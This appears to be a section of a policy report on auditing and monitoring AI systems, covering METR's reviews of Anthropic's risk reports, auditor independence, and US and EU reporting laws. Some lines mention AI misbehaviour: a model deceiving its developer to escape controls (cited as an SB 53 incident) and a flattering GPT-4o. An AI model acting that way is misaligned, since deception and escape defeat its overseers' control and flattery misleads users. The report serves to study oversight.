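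METR also disagreed with part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

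The public version of the August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

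Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "less than two" might imagine 1.3, and would not learn that the company was as close to its own threshold as 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

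In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, which may have influenced the filing. But Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so the assessment may have changed little. As with *Gender Shades*, it is hard to tell how much effect the audit had, and here there is no second company for comparison.

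### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges adds that about 35 people cannot keep watch on a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its government supervisor.

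The last objection is the most serious. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. It said a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, though financial auditors normally have stricter rules.

METR does not appear to be captured by the companies it audits. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier Anthropic model posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR also raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months.

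Still, published criticism cannot show what an evaluator chose not to investigate or felt unable to say, so the terms of access matter more than the evaluator's character. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, another review that METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. Anthropic made no redactions, but an evaluator whose work the company can block is a poor substitute for one free to publish.

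Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the November redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version. This would be a good compromise because a legislative committee or regulator could read the evidence in confidence. Competitors would learn nothing, and Anthropic would have to answer to a body it had not invited.

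### Accreditation, public money and a right of access

Governments could make outside audits more reliable by licensing auditors, changing who pays them, or giving them a legal right to enter.

Accreditation would give buyers some protection against incompetent or dishonest audit firms. At present, a consultancy can call almost any test an AI audit. The sepsis vendor could hire a consultancy that compares men with women but doesn't test for pregnant patients, and a hospital might not notice the omission. An accrediting body could set minimum tests, ban auditors from selling other services to the same client, and withdraw a licence after a bad audit.

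Accreditation risks favouring large firms and turning immature methods into fixed rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping the field. Buolamwini was a graduate student when she began testing face recognition, and would probably not have qualified for accreditation. Governments should therefore require it only for audits required by law, and leave journalists and academics free to test and publish without it.

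The evidence for changing who pays auditors is stronger than the evidence for the other reforms, though it comes from factories. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that auditors in other fields have often been compromised because the companies they audited selected and paid them, and urges policymakers to learn from research on those audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that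 a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than a chatbot's flattery, since experts may disagree about how much is too much. But many AI audits involve plain numbers, such as an impact ratio or the share of sepsis cases missed. New York could adopt much of the Gujarat system by charging employers a fee and assigning their auditors at random. This might cost more and leave employers with auditors who do not know their software, but those drawbacks seem acceptable if the alternative is letting employers shop around for an audit.

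A legal right of access would address the weakness that METR's work exposed, because a company could no longer drop an awkward question or end the visit. It would also give access to auditors whom no company would invite. Any deep access raises objections about security and trade secrets, and these are stronger when a company cannot choose who comes in. A government could also abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. Legislators could limit these dangers by giving the fullest access to a few vetted auditors, letting a court settle disputes over particular requests, and requiring the auditor to publish a list of what the company withheld.

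## Laws that turn monitoring into a duty

Several laws now require organisations to monitor their AI systems, keep evidence and report serious failures. Keeping evidence matters because even an auditor with a legal right to enter a company can examine only the records it has kept. The EU's duties are the most detailed, but most do not apply yet. US rules already bind some organisations, but each covers only one sector or a few very large developers.

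### Logs, monitoring and incidents in the EU's AI Act

The strictest requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text. In the Act, "provider" roughly means the developer.

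Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who checked a match.

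Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. The difference is odd, because someone investigating a death a year later could read the provider's documentation but might find that the logs from the time of the death had been deleted.

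Article 26 covers much of what the hospital in the earlier example neglected. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. This rule would probably have barred the hospital from leaving the tool running on the maternity ward after writing to the vendor in March.

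Under Article 72, providers must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, and check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. They must base this work on a written plan, which authorities can demand to see. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the Act does not specify what to measure, how often, or how bad a result must be before the provider acts.

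The European Commission was supposed to add detail in a binding template by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, removed that requirement. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Legislators wanted to let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation, which is reasonable for unusual products. But a binding template could have made every provider report results by group, and the inspector of a sepsis tool will now have to argue for such reporting case by case.

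Article 73 requires providers to report each serious incident to the authority in the country where the incident happened. They must report as soon as they establish a likely link to the AI system, and before a final deadline counted from the day they or the deployer learn of the incident.

| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
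| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a man with a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and he dies, the control room must tell the provider immediately after finding out, and then tell the authority. If the control room finds out on 1 March, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link between the system and the death, and by 11 March at the latest, though its first report can be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the evidence. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

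These deadlines do little good if nobody notices the harm. A provider that never compares its system's rankings with what happened to the callers may never learn that it has an incident to report, so reporting under Article 73 depends heavily on monitoring under Article 72. Near misses do not count as serious incidents, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to.

Under the AI Act, providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under the EU's separate rules on devices. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but anyone comparing AI failures across sectors will have to combine two sets of records. A sepsis tool that fails mainly on pregnant women might belong in both, if the authorities regard the failure as discrimination.

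The European Commission was legally required to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but did not publish a draft, with a reporting template, until 26 September, according to its *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus then changed the timetable.

### The new dates and who escapes them

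A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed them mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* places medical devices in the later group, so the sepsis tool has until August 2028.

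The Omnibus postponed the articles on logs and deployers by name, but it did not name Articles 72 and 73, which contain the monitoring and reporting duties. Read literally, those two articles have applied since 2 August 2026. However, they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. The duties therefore probably have nothing to apply to until December 2027, though it would have been better if the legislators had said so clearly.

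Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that sold its sepsis tool to private hospitals in 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties as long as the design stayed largely the same. That gives the vendor a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would help pregnant patients. A fixed final date for every system would be better.

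Once the duties apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The list of offences does not mention Articles 72 and 73, but it includes failing to run a proper quality management system, which must cover both monitoring and incident reporting.

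National authorities will also be able to examine a provider's documents and its training and test data, and to demand source code if those prove insufficient. Many outside auditors lack this access. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it will receive the incident reports and can enter offices, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

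### Federal agencies and the April deadline

The US has no equivalent law for AI in general. Instead, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, gave them instructions in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which, according to the National Law Review, means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights or safety. A sepsis tool in a veterans' hospital would probably qualify.

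Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these uses or stop them. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies must also list their AI uses every year and report any waivers, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The memorandum's main sanction is that an agency must stop any use that does not comply, and it imposes no fines.

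For *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs and several others had met the requirements, some agencies were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. These were largely the agencies' own accounts, and nobody outside the agencies had checked whether the monitoring found anything.

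Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, which exempted them from the requirements, FedScoop reports. This may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency that classifies its own systems can also choose a classification that avoids the rules, much as employers can under New York City's hiring law. The Small Business Administration, which had failed to publish inventories for years, listed no high-impact uses at all. OMB could ask agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade, which would take a few minutes per system.

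In March 2026 GAO found that the guidance also did not fully address the main privacy risks of AI. Monitoring makes this gap more pressing, because an agency that tracks a system's errors has to keep data about the people affected.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

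Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a death after someone steals a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers.

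New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53's most useful feature is that it can penalize a company for breaking its own published promises. But the company writes those promises itself, so it has some reason to make them vague. Both laws also leave out ordinary failures. Neither would have required OpenAI to report the flattering version of GPT-4o, or anyone to report invented fevers in a hospital's notes. The fines are small too, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

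The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws and has set up a task force to challenge them in court. According to the compliance company GLACIS (2026), only Congress or a court can override these laws, and neither had done so by June.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. The sepsis tool may not qualify, because federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

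If the tool is a device, its manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that it may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. A hospital must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer. These long-established rules work much better for a device that visibly breaks than for a sepsis tool that fails to give an alert.

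The FDA has no general rule that manufacturers must keep measuring an AI device's accuracy in use. This helps explain the earlier finding that only 9% of registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance. The agency can require such measurement for particular devices, and has encouraged monitoring plans in draft guidance.

The FDA's approach to updates is more demanding. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing its intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The sepsis vendor might propose retraining its model each year on more maternity records, and releasing the new version only if it missed no more than 12% of cases in any age group. It would have to state that limit before seeing the results, so it could not choose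 one to fit them. The plan is optional, however, and a vendor that never updates its model does not need one.

### Bank examiners

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. It mainly concerns generative AI and agents, because the OCC has separate principles for conventional models. The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, auditability and internal audit. These components are illustrations to guide an examiner's judgement and set no reporting deadlines or error limits.

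The OCC wants controls to depend on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need closer supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible rule that other regulators could copy.

The framework is much weaker than the AI Act on paper, but examiners already visit banks regularly, can demand records, and can order a bank to correct poor risk management. If a bank's AI agent began sending payments to the wrong accounts, an examiner could ask who had seen the error figures and why the agent was still running. Banks therefore already answer to what Bovens calls a forum, though under few specific rules. Providers of high-risk AI in the EU face many specific rules, most of which do not yet apply.

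### How a voluntary framework gains legal weight

A company's voluntary adoption of the AI RMF may later matter in court. The clearest example is Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The law protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines. It also protects one that discovers the violation through an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

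Because a Texas legal defence depends on the "latest version" of a NIST document, NIST can change the defence by editing that document. The Texas attorney general can demand a description of how a company monitors a system after deployment, and must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties for violations that cannot be corrected run up to $200,000 each.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes aligned with the AI RMF or a similar standard. It would also have given companies that followed such a framework a defence if they found and corrected a violation. The law was to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), but legislators delayed it and then replaced it on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing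 Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation.

The new law, SB 26-189, drops the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, LawFuel reports, and following the AI RMF no longer provides a defence. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology helps make an important decision about them in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) adds that companies must document intended uses and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

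People in Colorado will gain a right to correct wrong information and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider a decision. This could help someone a faulty system turned down for a flat. But explanations of single decisions rarely reveal that a system fails one group more than another, and companies no longer have to look for such patterns. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

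A contract can make the AI RMF binding without a statute. A promise to "align with the AI RMF" would be hard to enforce, for the reasons given earlier. The hospital should instead require the sepsis vendor to report missed cases by patient group every quarter and give 30 days' notice of each update, and keep the right to withhold payment if the vendor fails to do either. Patients usually cannot enforce the contract because they are not parties to it.

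Injured patients may be able to sue for negligence if they can show that the hospital or vendor failed to take reasonable care. Courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not always decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

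A patient's lawyer could similarly argue that a hospital should have counted missed sepsis cases, since a well-known federal framework recommends monitoring and most hospitals claim to do it. The hospital could answer that the framework is voluntary and leaves the details to each organisation. A judge or jury would decide. Courts have traditionally given professional custom more weight in medical cases than in others.

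### Whether legal credit rewards monitoring or paperwork

Supporters of legal credit for monitoring point out that the law can otherwise punish organisations for checking their own systems. The hospital's March figures would be powerful evidence against it, because they show that it knew about the problem in the maternity ward and kept the tool on. A hospital that had never collected such figures would not have created this evidence. A defence for organisations that find and fix their own faults reduces this incentive to stay ignorant. The Texas law is well designed in this respect, since a company must have discovered the violation to use the defence and cannot rely on written policies alone.

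Critics reply that following a framework is easier to prove with documents than with results. Suppose one vendor has a 200-page file covering every subcategory of the AI RMF but reviews its tool's performance only once a year. Another checks missed cases on every ward each month but has written little down. If a patient died, the first vendor would find it easier to show that it "substantially complies", although the second did more to protect patients. A court may also have no outside limit to judge the results against, since each vendor sets its own.

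There is not yet enough evidence to settle this. Colorado repealed its defence before it took effect, and the Texas law is less than a year old. The Texas defence is also of limited importance because the law mostly concerns deliberate wrongdoing. A vendor whose tool accidentally misses sepsis in pregnant women has not broken that law, so it does not need the defence.

The critics have the better argument about how most of these provisions are worded, but legislatures should improve the credit rather than abolish it. They could grant the defence only to organisations that set limits in advance, kept dated results for each affected group, and acted when a result passed the limit. The FDA's change plans already work partly this way. Small companies would find this harder than filling in a template, so regulators could accept pooled results from several customers.

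The law can also penalise missing evidence directly. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court can presume that the product was defective. For products sold after that date, a vendor that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but still lose a liability lawsuit.

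### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who has duties | Main records | Whom to tell, and when | Consequences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Logs for at least six months, monitoring plan | National authority or AI Office, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, withdrawal | Main duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
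| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Inventory, impact assessments, waivers | OMB and the public, yearly | Agency must stop the use | In force, practices due since 3 April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published risk framework, risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
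| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Complaints, incident files, tests of planned changes | FDA, usually 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for deaths in hospitals | Recalls, seizures, court action | In force |
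| OCC framework | National banks, through their examiners | Evidence that controls work | Examiners, when they ask | Orders to correct poor risk management | In use as guidance |
| Texas AI law | Developers and deployers, with no general duty to monitor | Description of monitoring, if requested | Attorney general, on demand | Up to $200,000 per violation | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers, with no general duty to monitor | Intended uses | Affected person, within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Up to $20,000 per violation | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
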